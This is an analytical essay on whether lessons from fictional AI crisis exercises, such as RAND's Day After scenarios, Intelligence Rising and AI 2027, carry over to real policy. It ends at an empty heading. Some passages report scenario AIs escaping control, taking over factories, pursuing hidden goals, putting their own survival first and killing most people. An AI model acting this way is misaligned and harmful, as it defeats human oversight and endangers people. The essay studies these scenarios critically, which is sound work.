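# Do conclusions from fictionalized AI policy scenarios transfer to real strategic decisions?

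## What fictionalized AI scenarios are and what transfer means

Governments, research institutes and AI policy groups run exercises in which officials respond to a fictional AI crisis. For example, a developer might lose control of a software agent, or a rival state might steal a powerful model, and the participants have to decide what to do. The practice is much older than AI policy. It began in military planning and spread to foreign policy, emergency management and corporate strategy, as the policy scholar Edward Parson (1996) recounts in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, a paper arguing for its use on climate change. In Parson's view, armed forces rely on it because they have to prepare for infrequent and novel threats. People who worry about severe AI incidents are in a similar position and use invented cases because they have few past ones to learn from.

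Organisers often fictionalize a scenario, which means inventing some or all of its actors, systems or events. A system-agnostic scenario refers to no particular real AI model or developer, though it may still involve real countries. Removing real names is meant to help participants speak freely, but their conclusions have to be useful when they return to work and deal with real companies and allies.

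Transfer means either that a conclusion reached in an exercise also holds for a real decision, or that officials use it in one. One can happen without the other. Parson notes that rigged Japanese naval wargames helped to mislead senior decision-makers into authorising the battle of Midway in 1942. Leaders have also ignored games that turned out to be right.

### Exercises, games and reports

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, usually in assigned roles, respond to an unfolding fictional event. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes manuals for these exercises. In its *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024), a facilitator gives updates on the situation and moderates the discussion while evaluators document it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an AI example, HAIWIRE, in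 which participants randomly draw an AI incident and then a series of complications, and work out a response to each.

In HAIWIRE, the players' decisions don't affect which complication they draw next, as they would in a wargame. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) says a wargame has human players, rules, a scenario, and consequences that follow from the players' choices. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists the same four features in an interview with the institution. She concedes that the historical record does not fit them, since archives of "wargames" include discussions around a table, board games and video games. Yuna Huh Wong offers a stricter test in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), which requires at least two opposing sides, each with an equal chance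 to affect the outcome. If the participants mostly review their own side's procedures, Wong calls the event planning. If they mostly comment as experts and seldom speak in role, she calls it a panel discussion. The name an organiser gives an event is therefore a poor guide to what happened in it.

A written scenario is a narrative of invented events. It has no players unless someone builds an exercise around it, and its readers draw their own conclusions.

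An after-action report is the organisers' written account of what happened in an exercise and what they conclude from it, and outsiders rarely see any other record. Schneider says that reports from the 1960s contained verbatim notes, and that summaries replaced them partly because the stenographers disappeared and partly because some candid remarks became very embarrassing to the people who had made them. Sponsored games now tend to produce a report "written for the sponsor's eyes". The frank remarks that some people value most in exercises are therefore the most likely to be left out.

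### One incident, written three ways

Brutger, Kertzer and three other political scientists, in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2022), describe abstraction as keeping the defining features of a thing and dropping those that vary with context. For example, "a nuclear weapon" is more abstract than "North Korea's Hwasong-14 intercontinental ballistic missile." They distinguish three dimensions of abstraction that designers can vary separately: whether the situation is presented as hypothetical, whether the actors are real, and how much context participants get.

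Here is an AI incident, entirely made up, with a real company in it:

> Google DeepMind tells the British government that an agent built on its newest model obtained a password for an electricity company's control network and used it. There were no power cuts, but Google DeepMind took nine days to notice.

With an invented company:

> Merrow Labs tells the British government that an agent built on its newest model obtained a password for an electricity company's control network and used it. The intrusion caused no power cuts, but Merrow took nine days to notice it.

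And with only "a frontier system", the trade's term for an AI model about as capable as any in existence:

> An agent built on a frontier system obtained a password for critical infrastructure and used it. The developer took nine days to notice.

A facilitator would introduce all three versions as hypothetical. The second changes the identity of the actor. The third does that and also leaves out the country, the kind of infrastructure, and the fact that nobody lost power. If a group of officials reacted more harshly to the third version than to the first, it would be unclear whether the missing name or the missing detail was responsible. Brutger and colleagues criticize survey experiments that change several kinds of abstraction at once for the same reason.

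Real company names also give participants context that invented ones lack. British officials know that Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American parent, which raises the questions of whether ministers can order a shutdown if the computers are abroad and who would contact Washington. The fictional Merrow Labs has no parent unless the designer gives it one, so if the designer doesn't think of it, these questions may never come up.

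### The argument for abstraction, and against it

The case for removing the names depends on candour, meaning that participants say what they think instead of what their office or employer requires.

1. Officials avoid criticising, in front of others, the companies their government relies on, its allies, and the policy they themselves carry out.
2. A useful discussion of an AI incident needs some of that criticism.
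3. Criticising an invented company, ally or policy costs the speaker little.
4. So officials speak more freely, and the discussion is more useful, when the scenario is fictionalized.

The first premise is easy to believe, and the embarrassments Schneider describes are some evidence for it, but the third is less convincing. If Merrow Labs has a London office and an American parent, everyone at the table will know which company it represents. The disguise may still give people some deniability afterwards, but it works less well than the premise implies.

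There are also ways to encourage candour without fictionalizing the scenario. Parson recommends non-attribution, a promise that nobody outside will learn who said what, to make participants more willing to take risks and explore half-formed ideas. Assigned roles can have a similar effect. Wong watched a State Department official play the government of a country hosting American forces. The official became flushed and angry with the United States, which appeared in the game under its own name. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people can speak against their own side even when it isn't fictionalized.

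The objection to abstraction is that it removes the details that real decisions depend on. Whether ministers act against a developer may depend on its contracts with the health service, or on a trade negotiation under way that month. A scenario without these details is easier to discuss because it is an easier problem. Parson says the most basic tension in designing such exercises is between staying close enough to the real issue to be relevant and moving far enough from it to provoke new approaches. Moving away from the present also doesn't reliably free people from their existing views. Parson warns that participants with established positions may refuse to accept the hypothetical premises, or may play in whatever way supports the views they hold outside the exercise.

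Another difficulty is that people given a spare description may "fill in the blanks", as Brutger and colleagues note. Told only of "a frontier system", one official may picture an American company and the next a Chinese one, and they will then argue about different events without noticing. This is a failure of information equivalence, the condition that changing one feature of a scenario does not change what participants assume about its other features. A sparse scenario also gives each remaining detail more weight. The nine-day delay is one of about three facts in the last version above, but it would be one of hundreds in a real crisis. Experiments that swap real names for invented ones, or add and remove detail, have measured some of these effects, with mixed results.

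Most of the disagreement is about what the exercise is for. Fictionalized scenarios remove the pressures under which real ministers will decide, so an official who would readily shut down the fictional Merrow Labs may never act against Google DeepMind. Officials' candour in the exercise helps show what the government is unprepared for, but it is misleading as a prediction of what the government will do.

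### Four kinds of conclusion

Organisers draw at least four kinds of conclusion from exercises, and each needs something different from the world outside.

| Conclusion | Example from the power-network incident | What would have to be true for it to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of what decision-makers will do | Ministers will wait for the developer's own report before acting | Real ministers know what the players knew and face similar pressures; repeated play gives the same result |
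| A diagnosis of missing plans or powers | No official can order the agent switched off | The gap exists in actual law and actual plans, and the scenario's author did not create it |
| A policy recommendation | Developers should have to report such incidents within a day | The diagnosis is right, the remedy would work on real companies, and its costs are worth paying |
| A change in the players | Energy and technology officials now know whom to call | The change lasts, the same people are in post when it matters, and what they learned is correct |

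External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's setting resembles the real one. An online questionnaire answered by serving ministers studies relevant people in an unrealistic setting, while a crisis simulation with students studies less relevant people in a more realistic one. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues count ecological validity among the strengths of wargames because players, like leaders, make decisions as a situation unfolds. But a realistic setting does not establish that the results would hold for other people, and Schneider's own games give mixed evidence on this. Military officers in South America were more willing than NATO players to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early, but undergraduates played much like experienced officials on questions of broad strategy.

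Forecasts are the most demanding kind of conclusion to transfer. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that a wargame "can never be truly predictive", because war depends on thousands of small accidents that no decision-maker controls. Wong adds that the same players may produce a different result the next time, for reasons that are hard to trace. A single exercise therefore shows only one of many possible outcomes. Parson gives the chilling example of a US Air Force game whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively to force Soviet concessions without starting a general nuclear war. Repeating an exercise helps. Over three years, Schneider's first large series put 580 players, in about 115 teams, through the same crisis. Few AI exercises come near that scale, and repetition does not fix a scenario that leaves out the pressures real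 ministers face.

A diagnosis is much easier to check, because nobody has to wait for a crisis. In a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, which Parson takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a planner realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as the military had thought, because households cooked with kerosene. Although the scenario was fictional, anyone could confirm the discovery by counting the fuel. Similarly, a lawyer could check in an afternoon the claim that no British official can order an agent switched off. But Wong points out that a game follows one path through events, so it does not give an organisation a full account of its shortfalls, and a game that exposes no gaps is weak evidence that there are none.

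Most exercises never test the recommendations that come out of them. Players who find that nobody reported the incident in time will propose a reporting duty, but the event ends before anyone sees how a company's lawyers respond to one. The choice of participants makes this worse. According to RAND, sponsors do not usually invite people hostile to the idea being examined, and they feel considerable pressure to declare the game a success. Wong advises combining games with studies and other evidence before recommending anything specific.

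The stated purpose of these games is often to change the players. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a game, tried at more than 30 events, that is meant to train AI developers and policy professionals as well as to explore possible futures. It is harder to establish whether players keep what they learn. The trade journal Domestic Preparedness criticised the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's sample feedback form for asking participants to rate eight general statements with no direct link to the exercise's objectives. Such a form records whether participants thought the day went well. Gripping games also carry a risk, because they can teach a wrong lesson as firmly as a right one.

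### What people can learn from a game

Parson addressed the same problem in the essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), sorting the uses of simulation games into four types and judging each one. A 2007 post on the blog *A Horse of Peas* summarises these judgements and quotes the essay at length.

Parson finds games mostly unsuitable as experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex one under controlled conditions. This weakens forecasts drawn from games and any claim that an exercise has tested a policy. Parson also doubts that games can teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem. To do so, a game's structure would have to contain insights that are true, important and fairly lasting. Other factors, which the participants may understand better than the designers, must not outweigh those insights in practice. The decision-makers would also have to act differently once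 they understood them. These conditions are hard for an AI exercise to meet. A designer who has never run a ministry may build in a lesson about rapid shutdown that any minister would rightly reject for legal or diplomatic reasons the scenario left out.

Parson is more positive about using games for creativity and insight, which provided most of the value of past games. Participants come up with ideas and connections they would not have found alone, and they have the standing to say that the designers got something wrong. Parson also saw promise in the remaining use, combining technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge into a view of the whole problem, though few people had tried it at the time.

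All of this depends on the debriefing, the discussion after play stops. Parson calls a "sober, critical postsimulation debriefing" essential because participants use it to test the game's lessons against their own knowledge and experience. With a fictionalized scenario, the debriefing is also the natural time to put the real names back and ask whether participants would still decide the same way. Wong suggests also using it to ask what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong.

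## RAND's Day After exercises on advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop modern wargaming, has run hundreds of simulated crises for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Since October 2025 RAND has published after-action reports on several scenarios, so outsiders can examine these exercises more closely than most.

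RAND used its Day After format long before applying it to advanced AI. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, a 1990s study, researchers took senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry through an invented crisis. RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation. Sean Lawson, a critic of disaster stories in cybersecurity policy, traces the name to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched (Lawson 2026, in *The Day After 2*).

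### One exercise from start to finish

In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. The exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who don't need to prepare. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate its actual head. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is the same as today's except where the script changes it.

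In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss options their imaginary staff drafted, and decide what to recommend to the President.

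The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls and whose goals are unknown. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The players discuss what to do, and at the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their earlier advice. In some sessions they also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

RAND writes both turns of a Day After exercise in advance, so players who spend the first turn threatening China get the same second turn as players who spend it shutting down robots. The Day After is a tabletop exercise, not a wargame, although RAND often calls its sessions games.

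During the discussion, a notetaker records the issues that the group's decisions depend on, the capabilities players wish they had, and the response plans ("playbooks") they think somebody should write. The notetaker also records needs that players only imply. After several runs with different people, the RAND analysts who watched review the notes and write a single report on all the runs. Smith and colleagues kept the format short so that they could repeat it with many kinds of participants.

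### Real countries and an invented company

RAND has also used this format to study a race with China, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), and a pandemic, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The newest report is *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe also ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers those sessions.

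| Scenario | Runs and players | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a leading US company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
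| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 runs of the two together | Advanced AI causes severe economic disruption |
| European sessions | 3 runs, 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a rival model with few safeguards then appears |

The American national security scenarios keep the real countries and add an invented event. The rival in Two Moonshots is China, and players in Robot Insurgency worried about the Taiwan Strait. The European scenario invents more, including an AI model, FlowGPT, and its developer, which the state has publicly backed and funded. The rival model in the second turn is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the government can no longer exert influence by pressuring a single developer.

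An American official already knows that sending ships towards Taiwan would make it hard to ask Beijing for help, but the designers had to invent the politics surrounding the fictional developer. Officials who acted against it would have to admit a failure of their own and turn on a company the state regarded as a strategic asset.

French officials may well have thought of Mistral, a Paris AI company, when they discussed the developer, while Dutch officials had no equally obvious candidate. If so, the three groups were discussing somewhat different companies under the same name. RAND didn't run a version with a real company, so nobody can tell whether using a fictional one made officials franker about their national champions.

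### What the players found

Most of the findings identify something governments lack. The European players had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They had no agreed point at which a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

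American players had a similar problem with information. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it claimed. In Robot Insurgency, players in every run wanted to shut down the dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are foreign.

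The most prominent finding from Robot Insurgency is that the players' response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require urgent cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

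This is partly a forecast, because it implies that real leaders who blame China will escalate. Two Moonshots produced a similar pattern. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. These beliefs may not have caused the advice, since someone who already wants to confront China has a reason to find the first-mover argument convincing. Either way, what a group recommended depended on who was in it, so these exercises are a poor way to predict what a particular government will do.

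Players went beyond diagnosing problems and recommended policies. Viral Uplift players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. The European players wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance, and to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with rogue AI, and backups for essential systems such as finance and food supply.

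None of the reports describes a group that played the crisis with such a measure in place. An agreed threshold might have saved the European players an argument, or it might have committed them to emergency measures too early. Players in two runs of Robot Insurgency did worry that building shutdown switches into robots and vehicles could harm security and civil rights. Some also wondered whether a switch would work on a machine that an attacker had already compromised. Two groups could not agree on the public's role. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed.

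There is much less evidence that the exercises change participants, although RAND says that preparing them is a main purpose. Each session ends with a question about their earlier advice, and the answers could provide some evidence. But Smith and colleagues don't report how many participants changed their minds or whether any acted differently back at work.

### How much the evidence supports

Smith and colleagues often write that players "in all exercises" raised a point, but this is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because most players in three of the four runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, whom RAND had picked for their knowledge of AI and its policy. Their table of participants lists only 17 current or former US officials among the 50 players, and 11 of those officials made up the whole fourth run. The third run had one official and eleven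 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues don't separate what the officials said from what the analysts said, so a reader can't tell whether the two groups disagreed. Crisis games have produced mixed evidence on whether officials decide differently from other players. The European sessions are stronger in this respect, since every player was a senior official.

RAND also made small changes to the script and options between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible if the aim is a useful conversation. But if designers adjust a script after seeing what earlier groups found interesting, later groups are more likely to find the same things interesting, and the designers will have caused some of the agreement between runs.

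RAND asked notetakers to look for missing capabilities and plans, including ones that players only implied, so every session was likely to produce a list of them. RAND's analysts then decided which issues had mattered most. Smith and colleagues don't describe any test of whether other analysts would have picked the same issues from the same notes, and the report contains no transcript. It also doesn't attribute remarks to individuals, which may have helped players speak freely, but a reader can't tell whether a claim about the government's powers came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst.

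RAND also did not compare the players with similar people who only read a briefing paper, or ask the players for their views before they started, so nobody knows how much the exercise contributed to their conclusions. People who work on AI policy may have arrived already convinced that Washington needs to be able to analyse AI models quickly.

Some of the findings come almost directly from the script. Robot Insurgency hides the attacker's identity for a whole turn while the government considers military action and a shutdown of digital systems, so players would naturally want to know who was responsible. The European scenario gives the government no trustworthy way to evaluate FlowGPT, and the players concluded that governments need one. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, already does such evaluations for Britain, so it was committed to this conclusion before the exercise.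 The conclusion may still be right, but the exercise adds little to the case for it.

The players' additions to the script are more informative. In the Robot Insurgency script, the government considers a general shutdown, but players asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. In one run, players pointed out that AI agents spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links that the government needed to organise its response. Only one group in four thought of this, but it is a good point however many people made it, and an agency can check whether it has a secure alternative. By contrast, a ranking of priorities like the one from Viral Uplift depends on who the players were, and more epidemiologists among the 119 could have meant more votes for disease surveillance.

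Smith and colleagues also did little to check their diagnosis against the real world. Their reference list has five works, none of them a law, a response plan or an audit of what agencies can do, so the finding that Washington would struggle to shut down robots and vehicles rests on the players' judgment. In the FlowGPT findings, the fictional government had to rely on voluntary assessments, although the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. The meaning of that finding depends on whether the designers left the law out or doubted that it would help in time. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) took a better approach to the role of business and civil society, combining five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review so that the players'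 views could be compared with other evidence.

### Why RAND claims needs and not predictions

RAND's researchers argue for asking what governments lack instead of what they will do. Nobody has seen AGI, and its effects could be very large but take many forms. Smith and colleagues therefore think the United States is unlikely to deal with it mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through particular crises, but think a government can still prepare plans and capabilities for those. Games are useful because players can reveal what matters in a problem that analysts don't yet understand. Rich Girven of RAND sums up the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

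This is a reasonable position, and it avoids several of the problems above, because a single run with unusual players can produce a useful list of gaps even though a forecast would need typical players and faithful repetition. But it still depends partly on prediction. Every government lacks plans for countless imaginable disasters, and a missing plan is worth writing only if something like the disaster is likely enough. The exercises can't show how likely it is, because the designers choose the disaster. Smith and colleagues chose a loss of control over AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while conceding that it is unclear how it might happen.

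Lawson argues that audiences forget this. When serious people rehearse a catastrophe, the news media treat the rehearsal as evidence that the catastrophe is coming. Lawson mainly criticises AI companies' own "day after" planning, not RAND's AI exercises, and accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile. But one of Lawson's examples is a RAND Day After study, published in 1996, that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. In October 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, Lawson noted that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Better defences may be part of the reason, and a single war doesn't discredit the method, but the example does show how a vivid script can direct attention to the wrong danger.

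RAND sometimes makes stronger claims for the exercises. Girven describes them, by then 52 runs of nine scenarios, as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. To support such conclusions, RAND would need stable scripts and some form of comparison. Shenk, Girven and colleagues warn at the start of their report on the 26 economic runs that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government has. Players in nearly every run warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. But RAND had asked them to imagine an economy in which advanced AI was causing severe disruption, so their warnings are weak evidence that such disruption will happen.

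RAND's most convincing findings are those that recur across scenarios. Players wanted governments to be better at assessing AI systems whether the problem was a race with China, a rogue agent or criminal misuse of FlowGPT, though many in Robot Insurgency thought this might require partnerships with AI companies. That ability would be useful in many crises, so the case for it depends less on any one scenario being realistic. However, RAND designed all three exercises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated groups had reached the same finding.

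Smith and colleagues also propose that future runs of Robot Insurgency may let players identify the attacker quickly, or give infrastructure better protection, to see how much it helps. That would be close to a proper test, and if RAND randomly assigned similar groups to the old and new versions, it could measure whether faster attribution changes what players recommend. The exercise still couldn't show that anyone can build such a capability, because the designers decide that it works in the script.

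## Role-playing a race to advanced AI: Intelligence Rising and AI 2027

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. Unlike in RAND's Day After exercises, the players' choices shape the next turn, and a game can end in a treaty, a war or a disaster caused by the AI. AI 2027, a written scenario published in April 2025, tells a similar story, and its authors run a game that starts partway through it. Both projects have reached influential people, and much of what their audiences might take as findings was assumed from the start.

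### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for the game after joining a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Early versions of the game had no fixed rules. The designers added them in 2019 and moved the game online during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes that version and what its facilitators learned from running it.

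The players divide into four teams. Two are governments, the United States and China, and two are technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, all under their real names. Each turn represents two years, and a game covers ten to fourteen years in about four hours. A turn goes like this:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as proposing a treaty, recruiting researchers or sabotaging a rival.
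2. Teams also divide their AI research effort among the projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances have to come before which others. Safety research is on the chart too, so it competes with research that makes AI more powerful.
3. Teams commit to their choices without seeing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of them secret.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and often rolling dice.

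"Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys such a system has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe. The facilitator keeps a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and has typically fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a tabletop exercise, but it also counts as a wargame. The facilitator has a great deal of power, because no rule covers what happens when the United States tries to take over Microsoft and the facilitator has to decide on the spot.

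### What the facilitators reported

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Theft of research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) was among the most common events, and some players learned only at the end that a rival had copied their work. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, but fighting never improved the outcome.

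Government teams mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI products had caused, while the companies moved on to the next products. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party cheated. The best endings came when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed a treaty with strong verification.

In almost every game, someone advocated for AI safety, and many of the players already cared about it. Yet no team ever held back a finished system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and those games often went better, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the pauses were perhaps less realistic.

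Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race, as long as a prior agreement protected the independence of Western states.

### How they gathered these lessons

All of this comes from what three facilitators remembered and wrote down. The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form after each game, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms and asked them to answer three questions independently. The facilitators then met, grouped their answers and agreed on what mattered most.

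Asking for separate answers first was sensible because it stops the most confident person from setting the agenda. It could do little about the three having designed the game together and swapped notes for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the reflections are not independent. The paper also gives few numbers. It describes events as happening in "most games" or "quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether "most" means 25 games or 40. The forms asked facilitators to rate eleven themes, including espionage and military threats, so even 17 forms could have supported a rough count.

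The players were also an unusual group. They came mainly by word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard advanced AI as one of the world's most serious risks. The other games were for AI companies, insurers, think tanks, students and similar groups, and governments do not appear as a category. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their knowledge of the subject makes their moves better informed, but they aren't the people who would decide whether to blockade Taiwan.

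Most of the players were also Americans or Europeans, so one of the stranger findings, that China behaved more responsibly than the United States, reflects a mostly Western idea of how Beijing would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether confident portrayals are accurate, and that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

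CSER says it surveys players before and after the game and will publish the results shortly. An earlier version of the paper on the 43 games (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) cites the player study as forthcoming work by Lara Mani, who helped develop the game. The study does not seem to have appeared as of December 2026. Until it does, the claim that Intelligence Rising changes how people think rests on the facilitators' impressions of players during and just after a game.

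### AI 2027 and the exercise built on it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might come to surpass people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. The story uses real countries and an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research. China steals one of its models, and OpenBrain then discovers that its most advanced system may be pursuing goals of its own. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

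Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out an existing company. Using a fictional company also let them stipulate that the leader was three to nine months ahead of everyone else without showing that any real company was. By early 2026 several companies were competing closely, and in the team's new story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), two invented rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

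Using real company names ties a scenario to the industry as it was when the designers wrote it. Intelligence Rising cast Alphabet and Microsoft as its American companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as a limitation that smaller start-ups went on to build many of the best models. Real names do at least let a reader see that the scenario is out of date.

About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the AI 2027 story. The AI 2027 exercise takes 8 to 14 people and four hours, and has been run more than 30 times, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Players have included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists. It begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any person and China has already stolen it. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning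 AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have reached a third world war.

A later event, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moved the start to January 2028. The facilitator plays "Reality" and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Dice can also determine the AI's goals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one run and drew a character that had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler sincerely reports that the game changed his thinking, but the AI was dangerous because of a dice roll.

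### What happened after publication

AI 2027 reached a much larger audience than any exercise. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions when they introduced a later interview with Kokotajlo. In May 2025, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat brought the forecast to a mainstream audience by interviewing Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month, US Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

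This is good evidence that the scenario reached someone near the top of the government, but much weaker evidence that it influenced a decision. Vance was already worried about losing to China, as much of Washington was, and someone who had never read the scenario could have given the same answer. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months later, was titled *Winning the Race*. Reading the story may have made Vance take the idea of a pause more seriously, but nobody recorded his views beforehand.

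Kokotajlo and colleagues said that AI 2027 was not a recommendation and that they were aiming at accuracy, but they have since made recommendations. In July 2026 they published AI 2040, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more transparent. It depicts the United States and China agreeing on a verified ban on runaway AI progress.

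Their forecasts have moved in both directions since 2025. When AI 2027 appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to clarify this. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

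The dates then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly.

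The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. From it they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a speed-up that came five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

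AI 2027 was roughly right about the technology, and more accurate than a reader would have guessed in early 2026, but that is little evidence about whether its politics are right. AI Futures Project explains that the exercise starts in April 2027 because this is the last point in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction, and that major governments will consider extreme moves after that. A minister would most want to know what those moves will be, which is the part AI Futures Project is least confident about.

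### Assumptions that come back as findings

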